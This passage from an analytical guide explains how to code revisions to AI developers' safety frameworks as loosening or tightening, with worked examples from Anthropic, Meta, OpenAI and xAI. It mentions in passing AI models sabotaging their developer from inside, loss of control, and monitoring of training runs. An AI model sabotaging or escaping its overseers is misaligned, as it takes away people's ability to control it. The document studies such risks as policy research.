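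This change looks closer to a plain loosening than Anthropic's or Naver's. The Beta used both a numeric trigger and a broad judgment, and the judgment already covered most of the situations that Version 2 covers. If a model's compute doubled during training but the model had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, the Beta required evaluation and Version 2 does not. It is harder to find a case where only Version 2 requires evaluation.

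### Rules, standards and who applies them

Lawyers call a numeric trigger a rule, and a test such as "significantly more capable" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, for example by banning driving above 55 miles an hour. If they instead ban driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and courts have to work it out each time. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often, and standards for situations that are rare or vary a lot.

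For frameworks, this suggests keeping numbers to decide when an assessment is due, since that question comes up with every new model. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a harder question, and it differs from model to model.

Anthropic's explanation of why its thresholds were hard to apply concerns weapons, not timing. In announcing version 3.0, it wrote that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. These are good reasons to distrust a fixed threshold for biological risk, but they do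 not explain why the company dropped the trigger of a fourfold rise in effective compute, which its staff could estimate, if only roughly.

Kaplow's comparison also assumes that a court will apply the standard, whereas in a safety framework the developer usually applies its own. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, argued in 2024 that version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had moved from precisely defined thresholds and safeguards to qualitative descriptions. It said this made the company less accountable and left the public to trust that it would handle matters well. The blogger thezvi made a similar argument about version 3.0 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that "the central principle is trust" because the design rests on flexibility and "strong" arguments, and Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

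Some commenters on Stein-Perlman's post thought SaferAI's criticism overrated the old numbers. One commenter conceded that version 2.0 was vaguer but denied that the first version had been precise. The first version set a limit of 50% success on tasks related to autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running). It was unclear whether the 50% applied to five tasks listed in an appendix or to a wider class that included them as examples. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of misdescribing this threshold but withdrew the accusation after a long exchange.

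The two readings can give different results, so a number settles a dispute only if the text also specifies what to count. Suppose a model can do exactly half of a large class of tasks, and a tester draws five at random. There is a 50% chance that the model will pass two or fewer. It would then be under the limit on the five-task reading but exactly at the limit on the wider reading.

Numbers may also bind less than they seem to because the developer can rewrite them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on version 3.0, defends Anthropic's move away from "hard commitments" by noting that the company could always revise its policy. That is true, but rewriting a number visibly changes the text, as the move from three months to six did, whereas a developer can become more relaxed about what counts as "significantly more capable" without editing anything.

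Anthropic still uses numbers elsewhere. In version 3.4, its threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It responded with more detailed definitions, including figures, whereas it had replaced the numbers in the assessment trigger with a judgment.

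### Three questions for the coder

When a judgment replaces a number, a coder can ask:

1. Does the old text bind in some case where the new one does not?
2. Does the new text bind in some case where the old one does not?
3. Could an outsider show a breach of the old text, and of the new one?

The answers to questions 1 and 2 give the direction, as in the permitted-conduct test. Question 3 is about checkability, and the coder should record its answer in a separate column.

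| Change | Old text binds alone | New text binds alone | Direction | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 4x model in limited internal use | Released model much improved by fine-tuning | Incomparable | Old: hardly, since effective compute is private. New: yes for a late report, no for a doubtful judgment |
| xAI, June 2026 | Model with 55% dishonesty on MASK | Model with a low rate and another risk that xAI finds unacceptable | Incomparable, narrowly | Old: yes, by running MASK. New: no |
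| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Sixfold gain within a quarter | Sensitive new use with no performance gain | Incomparable | Old: no, for lack of a unit. New: only if Naver publishes its assessments |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Compute doubles with no threshold in sight | Few cases, if any | Probably a loosening | Old: no, since effective compute is private. New: no |

xAI's change has the clearest loss of checkability. In Anthropic's case the public may even have gained, because anyone with a calendar can see whether a Risk Report is more than six months overdue from the last one. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records has lost something, since those records would have shown whether a model had passed the fourfold mark. Anthropic does commission a third-party review about once a year, but Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that Anthropic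 decided whether a model was significantly more capable, and may have no mandate to ask whether the decision was right. For this reason the coder should note whether "outsider" means a member of the public or an auditor.

Zhu's codebook gives all such changes one label, weakening. Its written rules do not mention numbers, but one of the worked examples that anchored the coding counts removing a quantity from a threshold as a weakening, and Zhu's note on the xAI row cites that example. This is a sensible presumption, since vaguer wording often allows everything the number allowed and more. The rule is also easy to apply, which helps coders agree.

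Treating the loss of a number as a weakening goes wrong when the number was lenient. Suppose a developer replaces "fewer than half of the model's answers will be dishonest" with "dishonest answers will be rare". No reasonable reading of "rare" includes 49%, so the new wording allows less dishonesty and the change is a tightening. Outsiders would still find a breach harder to prove, because people could disagree about whether 5% is rare. Zhu's codebook would count this change as weakened, either because it removes a number or because it makes the commitment stricter but a breach harder to prove, and the rule for mixed changes applies.

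The rule also makes it unclear why a change counts as weakened. Someone who cares mainly about accountability may want to count every lost number, and the codebook allows that. But they then cannot distinguish xAI's change from one in which the developer allowed itself more. A better version would keep the presumption but let the coder rebut it with a concrete case that only the new text forbids. The xAI row would then be coded "incomparable, checkability lost", and the row with "rare" "tightened, checkability lost".

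## Widening a rule while softening its consequence

xAI gave up one number in one clause. Larger revisions move several clauses at once, and developers often bring more models or risks under a rule while requiring less of themselves when the rule applies. Their announcements tend to lead with the first part. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the second version of the company's framework as "more rigorous" and said that it broadened the risks Meta evaluates. Meta did not mention in that post that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", although it listed the change in the framework's change log.

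### Meta's "Do not release"

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) sorted its most advanced models into three risk levels: Moderate, High and Critical. A High model gave significant help towards a "threat scenario", such as a small group of unskilled people carrying out complex biological work, but not enough to make it happen. The rule for High models was "Do not release". In April 2026, the second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changed this to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may now deploy a High model once it has "defined, implemented and validated" mitigations that reduce the risk to that of a Moderate model.

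Whether this is a loosening depends on what "Do not release" meant. The old entry also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate levels, and the entry for Moderate models read "Release". Meta may therefore have banned releasing High models altogether, or only until it had reduced their risk.

The best evidence for an absolute ban is in the old section on evaluation. Meta wrote that if tests showed a model was High, "we will not release the frontier AI externally", and it gave no exception. In the next sentence, it promised to test the mitigations of models it was not considering for external release. Mitigations could therefore be useful even for a model that Meta never released externally, so the instruction to mitigate does not imply that a release would follow.

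Other passages suggest a ban that lasts until the risks are mitigated. Meta said its thresholds would, in the extreme, restrict development or release "until risks can be mitigated". It also promised to weigh risks against benefits when deciding how to release any model below Critical, including High models. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* also reported that Meta would hold back a High model until it had put mitigations in place.

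The two sets of passages fit together if Meta assigned the risk level after mitigation. Meta then could not release a model that was still High with its protections on, but could release one whose protections had brought it down to Moderate. Version 1.1 is unclear on whether Meta did this for High models. It did take mitigation into account for Critical models, because it would assign that level only if it could not mitigate the risk further. In version 2, Meta assigns levels according to the risk before mitigation. "High" may therefore cover different models in the two versions, and a coder comparing the two entries may be comparing risk with protections to risk without them.

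If the old ban was absolute, the change is a loosening, because Meta may now release models that it previously had to keep inside the company. If the ban lasted only until Meta mitigated the risk, the change is a small tightening, because Meta must now validate its mitigations as well as put them in place.

Meta's change log seems to support the first reading. Meta writes there that all thresholds "now permit proceeding" with sufficient mitigations, which implies that some did not before. But this includes the Critical level, where the old text already let Meta resume development once it had identified adequate mitigations. If "now" is wrong for Critical models, it is weak evidence about High ones. Reading the ban as temporary fits more of the old document but is hard to reconcile with the unqualified sentence in the evaluation section, so the coder should record the change as reading-dependent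 and give both directions.

Version 2 also contains a stricter-sounding condition, but only in the part on chemical and biological risks. Meta will not deploy a High model externally without "strong additional evidence" that its mitigations can withstand attacks well enough to bring the risk down to moderate. Meta illustrates this standard with BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse to give information that could help someone build biological weapons. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers attack it with a typical set of methods. A model that answered unsafely in 60% of the attacked cases could therefore still meet the standard in the example. Meta may raise these numbers, but "strong" evidence as illustrated here need not mean that the safeguards nearly always hold.

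Version 2 loosens the access rule under any reading of the ban. Version 1.1 limited access to a High model to a core research team. Version 2 instead requires "heightened access controls" on the model's weights, which could leave far more employees with access.

Meta tightened its rule at the Critical level, although the new label, "Develop with Mitigations", sounds much softer than the old one, "Stop development". Meta could previously resume development once it had *identified* adequate mitigations, whereas it must now implement and validate them first. The new table gives a vaguer condition, that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the explanation below the table contains the firmer one. A coder who relied on the labels alone would probably get the direction wrong.

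### What Meta's wider scope requires

Version 2 of Meta's framework adds loss of control as a third risk domain, alongside cyber risks and chemical and biological risks. Meta now asks whether a model could leave the company unable to evaluate AI before deployment or monitor it in operation. It must run harder tests on any model that can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If a model could contribute substantially to a loss of control, Meta must treat it as High or Critical. This part of the revision clearly tightens the framework, because version 1.1 let Meta release such a model if it posed no cyber, chemical or biological risk, and version 2 forbids this unless Meta has validated its mitigations.

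The change log also mentions "new emerging risk areas": radiological and nuclear risks, and physical autonomy, which covers AI that controls machines such as drones. For these, Meta describes what it "could" or "may" do. It does not commit to any test, and no result would delay a release. The framework now covers more subjects but adds no restrictions on what Meta can do in these areas.

According to its change log, Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for both High and Critical models. This probably widens the rule for Critical models. A model used to qualify only if a threat scenario would not occur without it, and it can now qualify if its continued development could be a "material factor" in the scenario. For High models the log is misleading, because the old standard was "significant uplift", and it is unclear whether a material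 factor is a lower bar.

Meta sometimes widened and narrowed a threshold in the same sentence. One old cyber scenario described an AI that could break into a fully patched corporate network with state-of-the-art security. The new scenario requires only a target with security practices typical of its class, so weaker models could qualify. But the attack must now also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Both changes affect the rule's trigger and leave its consequence the same.

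### Anthropic's promise to pause

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the AI policy organisation GovAI, traces Anthropic's pause commitment to the first version of its policy. In that 2023 version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next risk level.

Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not implement a required safeguard immediately, it promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. This loosened the limits on Anthropic's conduct, because it could continue with a substitute where it previously had to stop. The public lost no protection if the substitute was as good, but Anthropic decided whether it was.

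Version 3.0 limits the duty to delay to cases where Anthropic has a significant lead over other developers. It also removes the opening commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from implied unilateral pauses "the biggest change of RSP v3".

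However, Anthropic had already widened an exception to the old promise, as Williams and Freund describe. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

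A fair comparison has to include this exception. The table assumes that Anthropic has a new model but neither the required safeguards nor an equally good substitute for them.

| Position of Anthropic's rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Anthropic may not proceed | Anthropic must delay |
| One has passed the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic may proceed |
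| Close behind, but either short of the threshold or equally well protected | Anthropic may not proceed | Anthropic may proceed |

Only the last row differs. The change is still a loosening, because on delay, version 3.0 allows everything that version 2.2 allowed and more. But it is smaller than "Anthropic drops its pause" suggests, and its size depends on how often rivals are close behind without being reckless.

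Version 3.0 does include some protection in that last row. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's mitigations are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the costs are comparable. Anthropic also keeps some commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, such as maintaining its current protections against chemical and biological misuse. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even those.

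A coder should not use the company's later conduct to fill this gap. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic decided to delay pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. The delay suggests that Anthropic is still willing to slow down, but it is not evidence that the policy required it to.

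### What Anthropic gave in exchange

Version 3.0 adds the Risk Reports described earlier, a public roadmap of safety goals, and external review. Anthropic, GovAI's writers and Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about how much these additions make up for the weaker promise to pause.

Anthropic argued that the old design had become unworkable because its capability thresholds gave ambiguous results, the US government had turned towards competitiveness, and a single company could not realistically meet the highest safeguard levels. On the last point it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It instead separated what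 it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic expects the roadmap to put pressure on its staff, as the old requirements did. The goals are public and Anthropic will grade its progress towards them, but it describes them as nonbinding. Some are quite specific, such as developing a red-teaming method that outperforms the combined contributions of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme.

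Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the revision and became more positive. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment. Still, they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the reports for covering models Anthropic uses internally and for explaining its decisions to proceed.

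Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the reports.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was more sceptical and thought the new design ultimately depended on trust in Anthropic. If he is right, the reports and the roadmap cannot replace the promise to pause, because readers who have lost trust in the company have little reason to believe what it says about itself.

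Nobody here disputes that the promise to pause became weaker. They differ over what it was worth, and this depends largely on whether Anthropic would have kept it. Williams and Freund's doubts about that affect how much protection the public lost, but they don't affect the direction, because the old text forbade proceeding in the last row of the table whether or not Anthropic would have obeyed. (Karnofsky's argument that the company could always revise its policy is a separate one.)

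According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 adds a requirement for external review, but only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. A highly capable model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots, so the requirement applied to no model when it was introduced. It could start to apply as models improve, so the coder should record it as a tightening that takes effect at a certain capability level and check in later years whether any model has reached it.

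### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 clause on rival releases is a loosening under the permitted-conduct test, but it looks like an exchange because OpenAI may lower its safeguards but must disclose publicly that it has done so. A coder who counted the disclosure duties as new transparency commitments might call the clause a two-way change, although those duties apply only if OpenAI uses the exception.

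The conditions still limit how far OpenAI may loosen its safeguards. The safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, whereas AiNews reported that they must stay above "the industry norm". If most developers blocked 90% of dangerous requests and a reckless newcomer blocked 10%, the AiNews wording would require OpenAI to block more than 90%. Under the actual wording, OpenAI could block far fewer, as long as it blocked more than 10%. Coders who rely on press summaries could therefore get the size of a loosening wrong even when they get its direction right.

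OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This condition is easier to meet when rivals have weaker safeguards, because one more source of a dangerous capability adds less risk if an unprotected model already offers it. OpenAI starts from its full safeguards and may reduce them if a rival is careless. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception, but under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic starts from a lower level of safeguards and raises it if others do or if it has a clear lead.

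As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not published its rewritten Preparedness Framework, so there is no new version of the clause to code. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) hints at what the rewrite may contain. It says OpenAI will "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The company already requires monitoring of all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, its earlier flagship. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are "expected to pause the activity".

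If OpenAI wrote this rule into the framework, that would tighten it, since Version 2 requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. The coder would also need to check whether the rewrite keeps the duty for Critical models, the release conditions for High ones and the clause about rivals. A missing duty may have moved to the separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to cover its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026).

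### Checking whether the new scope binds

A coder who suspects an exchange of this sort can work through it as follows:

1. Name the object whose scope grew, such as the models covered, the risks tested or the information published.
2. Name the duty that shrank, and find the sentence that states it in each version.
3. Look for something the developer could do under the old text that the new scope forbids. If there is nothing, the wider scope carries no duty.

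The third step uses the permitted-conduct test on the added part alone. The table applies all three to the cases so far.

| Change | What grew | What shrank | What the new scope forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, loss of control | Risks that can make a model High or Critical | Nothing | Deploying such a model without validated mitigations |
| Meta, physical autonomy | Risks that Meta describes | Nothing | Nothing |
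| Meta, High models | Evidence that mitigations work | Limit on internal access, and the release ban if it was absolute | Deploying with unvalidated mitigations |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Public reporting | Duty to pause | Staying silent about risks |
| OpenAI, clause about rivals | Disclosure after a rival's release | Duty to keep the required safeguards | Nothing, unless OpenAI uses the exception |

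The coder should record a loosening in one row even when another row shows a tightening. Meta's new duties on loss of control are a tightening, but they do not restore the old limit on who may use a High model for biology. Someone who sees only the heading "expanded scope" could easily assume that the new duties make up for the lost limit.

### Why a report does not replace a limit

A duty to publish a report, unlike a duty to pause, lets a developer go ahead once it has published. For example, Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that a new model poses an unacceptable risk, explain that its rivals are just as dangerous, and deploy the model. This would comply with version 3.0 if Anthropic had no significant lead and kept its unilateral protections in place. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed the exception for reckless rivals to deploy the model.

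A quick way to tell the two kinds of duty apart is to ask whether the developer could still proceed after writing the worst honest report possible. Meta must publish its preparedness reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but this duty doesn't stop a deployment, whatever the report contains. A separate deployment rule can, because it requires Meta to validate its mitigations first.

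Version 3.0 comes closer to a limit in one situation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk (how much its model adds to the risk that other models already pose). They could refuse, but they are approving a report and not a release. Williams and Freund list board sign-off before deploying highly capable models among the commitments Anthropic could have added.

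The best reply is that a report may protect the public better than a limit the developer has reasons to avoid triggering. Under the old policy, Anthropic faced expensive safeguards or even a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had an incentive to conclude that the model had not. With less at stake, it can describe the danger more frankly. Governments, customers and staff might then act on what it publishes, perhaps earlier than they would have under the old policy. If Anthropic would never have paused anyway, the public has gained information and lost very little.

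This is a serious argument about protection, but it depends on somebody acting on the reports. Anthropic justified giving up the old promise partly by writing that safety-oriented discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". The same political climate makes officials less likely to respond to a worrying Risk Report. Customers and employees could still apply effective pressure, but Anthropic has more influence over what they read, since it writes the report and decides what to redact.

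The reply would be much stronger if a Risk Report had led a government to step in or Anthropic to hold back a model. Such cases would be evidence about what the reports achieve and would belong in a note on protection. They would not change the direction of the pause commitment, so the coder should still mark it as loosened and record the reports as a separate tightening of disclosure.

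## Checking changes that are called clarifications

Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a rewrite, so readers knew to look for what had been removed. Developers describe many smaller edits as clarifications, minor updates or adjustments, but some of these edits have dropped duties, so each one needs checking. If an edit only makes the old meaning clearer, the developer is allowed to do the same things as before, and the coder should record no change.

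### What the developer's wording reveals

The table sets some descriptions that developers gave of their own revisions beside what they did to the text.

| Developer's wording | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.0: "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models" | Named the attackers in scope, and dropped a commitment to protect models under the lower standard against scaled attacks and distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) |
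| Anthropic, 2.1: "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds need stronger safeguards | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and dropped a promise about preparing evaluations for the next safety level |
| Anthropic, 3.4: "now requires" sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Ended the duty to share them with all regular-clearance staff |
| Microsoft: "adjusting" a review period | Lengthened it from six months to twelve |

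The verbs in these entries are a poor guide to the direction of a change. "Now requires" sounds like a new duty, although the old one was larger. That entry is still the most useful of the four, because Anthropic states the old audience next to the new one and readers can see that it shrank. Anthropic's stated reason is that some material has become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Google DeepMind said that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which could mean that it raised the bar, lowered it, or kept it the same and improved the wording.

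A developer may also describe the same revision differently in different places. On its policy page, Anthropic lists the additions in version 2.1 but leaves out that it dropped its promise to define evaluations for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It does mention this in the changelog at the back of the policy, where it argues that thresholds do not come grouped in neat levels. For version 3.1, Anthropic lists two updates on the policy page and says they do not "significantly change the substance", but in the changelog it lists three and acknowledges that one "involves some substantive changes". Coders should therefore read every account they can find before deciding whether the developer disclosed a change.

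A marked-up copy shows which words changed but not always the effect of the change. For two of the five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Anthropic's marked-up text does not indicate a direction, so readers have to work it out themselves.

A stated reason for a change does not settle its direction either. Anthropic gave a reason for rewriting its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, but readers still have to compare the texts. The old threshold (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, 2026) covered models that could significantly help threat actors make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) calls this a narrowing and worries about looking only at that path. He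 is right about the kind of help, since a model that greatly assists a team without replacing its expert no longer qualifies. But Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. A model that could replace the expert for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 crosses only the new threshold. Each threshold therefore covers models that the other does not, which makes the two versions incomparable.

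A developer's description of a change is more credible when it goes against the developer's interest. A company has little reason to falsely admit that it weakened a commitment, but it would probably like readers to believe that an edit is minor whether or not that is true. Coders can usually accept an admission of loosening after a quick check, but they should test a denial against the text.

### Three questions

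A coder can test a claimed clarification by asking:

1. Could a reasonable reader of the old text have arrived at the new meaning?
2. Does any concrete case come out differently?
3. Did people outside the company rely on a different meaning?

The first two questions settle the direction. If the edit changes no case's outcome under any reasonable reading of the old text, it is a clarification and the commitment is unchanged. If it changes the outcome of some case under every reasonable reading, it is substantive, whatever the developer calls it. If it changes outcomes only under some reasonable readings, the developer has picked a reading, and the change is reading-dependent.

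Suppose a developer replaces "bimonthly" tests with tests "every two months" and calls this a clarification. Nothing has changed if "bimonthly" meant every two months, but if it meant twice a month, the developer has cut the frequency of its testing by three quarters.

The third question helps with these in-between cases. Reliance on a reading cannot change what the old words meant, but it is evidence that the reading was reasonable, and it identifies who lost something when the developer chose the other one. Asking about reliance also guards against a company that acts on the convenient reading first and rewrites the text afterwards. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its first policy had specified for testing autonomy. It acknowledged that an ambiguity in that policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update", which it had not made. Version 2.0 then resolved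 the ambiguity by dropping prespecified evaluations. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and they may have been. But a coder who accepted version 2.0 as a clarification on this point would also be accepting that the company had followed the old policy.

US courts ask similar questions about the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which a commission amends regularly. A judge normally applies the edition in force at sentencing, but uses the one in force at the time of the crime if the newer edition would unconstitutionally increase the punishment. Under the Guidelines, the judge must still consider later amendments that are clarifying rather than substantive, on the theory that a clarification explains what the older edition already meant.

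The appeals courts have no single test for telling clarifying amendments from substantive ones. They commonly ask whether the commission rewrote the guideline itself or only its commentary, whether it called the amendment a clarification, and whether the amendment resolves an ambiguity or overturns courts' reading of the old text. They give weight to the commission's description but don't treat it as decisive.

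Two of these factors apply to safety frameworks with small changes. Resolving an ambiguity corresponds to the first question, and overturning a settled reading corresponds roughly to the third. The difference between guideline and commentary applies poorly, because developers put binding material in footnotes. The commission's description of a change also deserves more trust than a developer's, because the commission writes rules for other people's cases, while a developer that labels its own edit is also judging its own past conduct.

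If an edit only clarified a security requirement, a company that meets the new wording was already meeting the old one. If the edit was substantive, the company may have been in breach until it changed the text. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so whether an edit was only a clarification could now matter in a legal dispute as well as in coding.

### Which insiders the security standard must stop

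Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard is a set of protections against the theft of model weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it did not have to withstand, according to a footnote, were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable staff working for or under pressure from a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". On its policy page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". On May 22, it announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

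The old text does not easily bear the new meaning. A writer who excludes one narrow group normally leaves everybody else in. Anthropic's phrasing, that the old footnote "explicitly" excluded only that group, allows that the standard excluded others implicitly. But two kinds of case come out differently on the ordinary reading:

- An engineer with access to the weights decides, without any government's involvement, to copy and sell them. The old standard had to withstand this and the new one does not.
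- A foreign government bribes an employee with no special skills. The old exclusion covered only highly sophisticated people, and the new one covers anyone a state has compromised.

The edit therefore loosens the standard. Anthropic may now claim to meet it with security that would fail in both cases. Anthropic called the change "minor", but there is much less evidence about its size.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected publicly the day after the activation. He described the exception as covering any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", and noted that Anthropic had not explained the phrase. It might mean a few engineers who handle the files directly. He guessed that it covers everyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff. In the changelog, Anthropic referred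 to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", but it has given no figure.

Greenblatt also argued that the exception weakens protection against attackers who remain in scope. Organised criminals typically break in by taking over an employee's account, so security that could not stop the employee may not stop the criminals either. But if Anthropic must still withstand criminals who control an engineer's account, it needs many of the same defences as against a dishonest engineer, so the exception reduces its obligations less than it seems to. The coder cannot tell from the text how much Anthropic intended the two sets of defences to overlap.

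Anthropic justified the edit by pointing to the dangers ASL-3 is meant to address. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about many people getting access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on any question) than through theft. For automated AI research, it worried about models sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't involve theft. Greenblatt replied that others may steal a model because it is valuable, and it could then spread to people who want weapons. He was more worried about automated research, because a less careful developer that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own work. He added that ASL-3 has to suffice for every model short of the next threshold, which Anthropic had set very high.

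These arguments are about protection, so a coder can identify the direction of the change without deciding between them. Even if Anthropic is right that the requirement added little safety, the change loosened it.

The best evidence about the size of the change comes from Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He later wrote that people at the company had disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to be able to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not, and he believed Anthropic probably met this weaker requirement even without a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, one of its main new measures. He called the weaker requirement achievable "but not very ambitious".

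His account supports Anthropic on the first question, because it shows that some insiders took the old standard to mean what the new one says. It weakens the company's claim that the revision was minor, because he describes the two readings as very different. He was writing about the standard in general and did not discuss the footnote, so his account is only indirect evidence about the edit.

Greenblatt also questioned the timing of the footnote change. Under the policy, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model required it. He suspected that the measures it had ready met the new standard but not the old one, since otherwise it had no obvious reason to change the footnote that week. He also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or a late security review might have revealed a weakness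 that it then covered in some other way. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

One commenter defended last-minute edits in general, arguing that companies understand a risk better as it approaches, so an unbiased company could sometimes conclude late that a lower bar is enough. Greenblatt accepted some of this but answered that a published policy lets outsiders object before it applies, which they cannot do if the company changes it days beforehand. He wanted a norm against such edits unless the company gives a good explanation. He also gave Anthropic credit for logging its changes publicly and thought most other developers had worse policies.

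A coder would record this change as "loosened, size unknown" and note that the company described the revision as minor. Zhu's main data exclude it, along with the other redlined pairs.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research determines when a model counts as "highly capable". Anthropic then has additional duties, including outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and, if it is clearly ahead of its rivals, a delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A threshold that fewer models cross is therefore looser. Anthropic has worded the threshold in three ways in 2026, and did not change it in versions 3.2 and 3.3.

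Version 3.0 had a single sentence, under which the threshold applied once Anthropic judged one of its models able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Version 3.1 replaced this with the two routes described earlier: replacing Anthropic's research staff, or doubling the pace of progress. The second requires AI capabilities to progress at twice the rate that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for much of it and the trend, if it continued, *could* lead to even greater acceleration.

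Version 3.4 kept both routes and made the second harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, sustained over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must now be *likely*, not just possible.

Anthropic said it made the first rewrite because readers had asked whether "compress two years into one" meant that AI progress as a whole moves twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. These differ because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait for the same computers. Version 3.1 settles on the first meaning, which is the more natural reading of "AI progress". A footnote gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and better methods bring another threefold gain, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such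 years into one, which gives 81-fold growth. A reader who took "double" to mean eighteenfold growth would set the bar far too low, but the old sentence already implied 81-fold growth. Anthropic's description of these changes as clarifications is accurate, though it needs a note that the bar rose under the less natural reading.

The other edits do not resolve that question. To see their effect, suppose, using invented numbers, that progress averaged 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and that the fastest sustained rate without AI help was 10 points a year.

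| Situation | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress holds steady at 10 points, but would be 5 without AI | Not crossed | Crossed, if further acceleration is possible | Not crossed |
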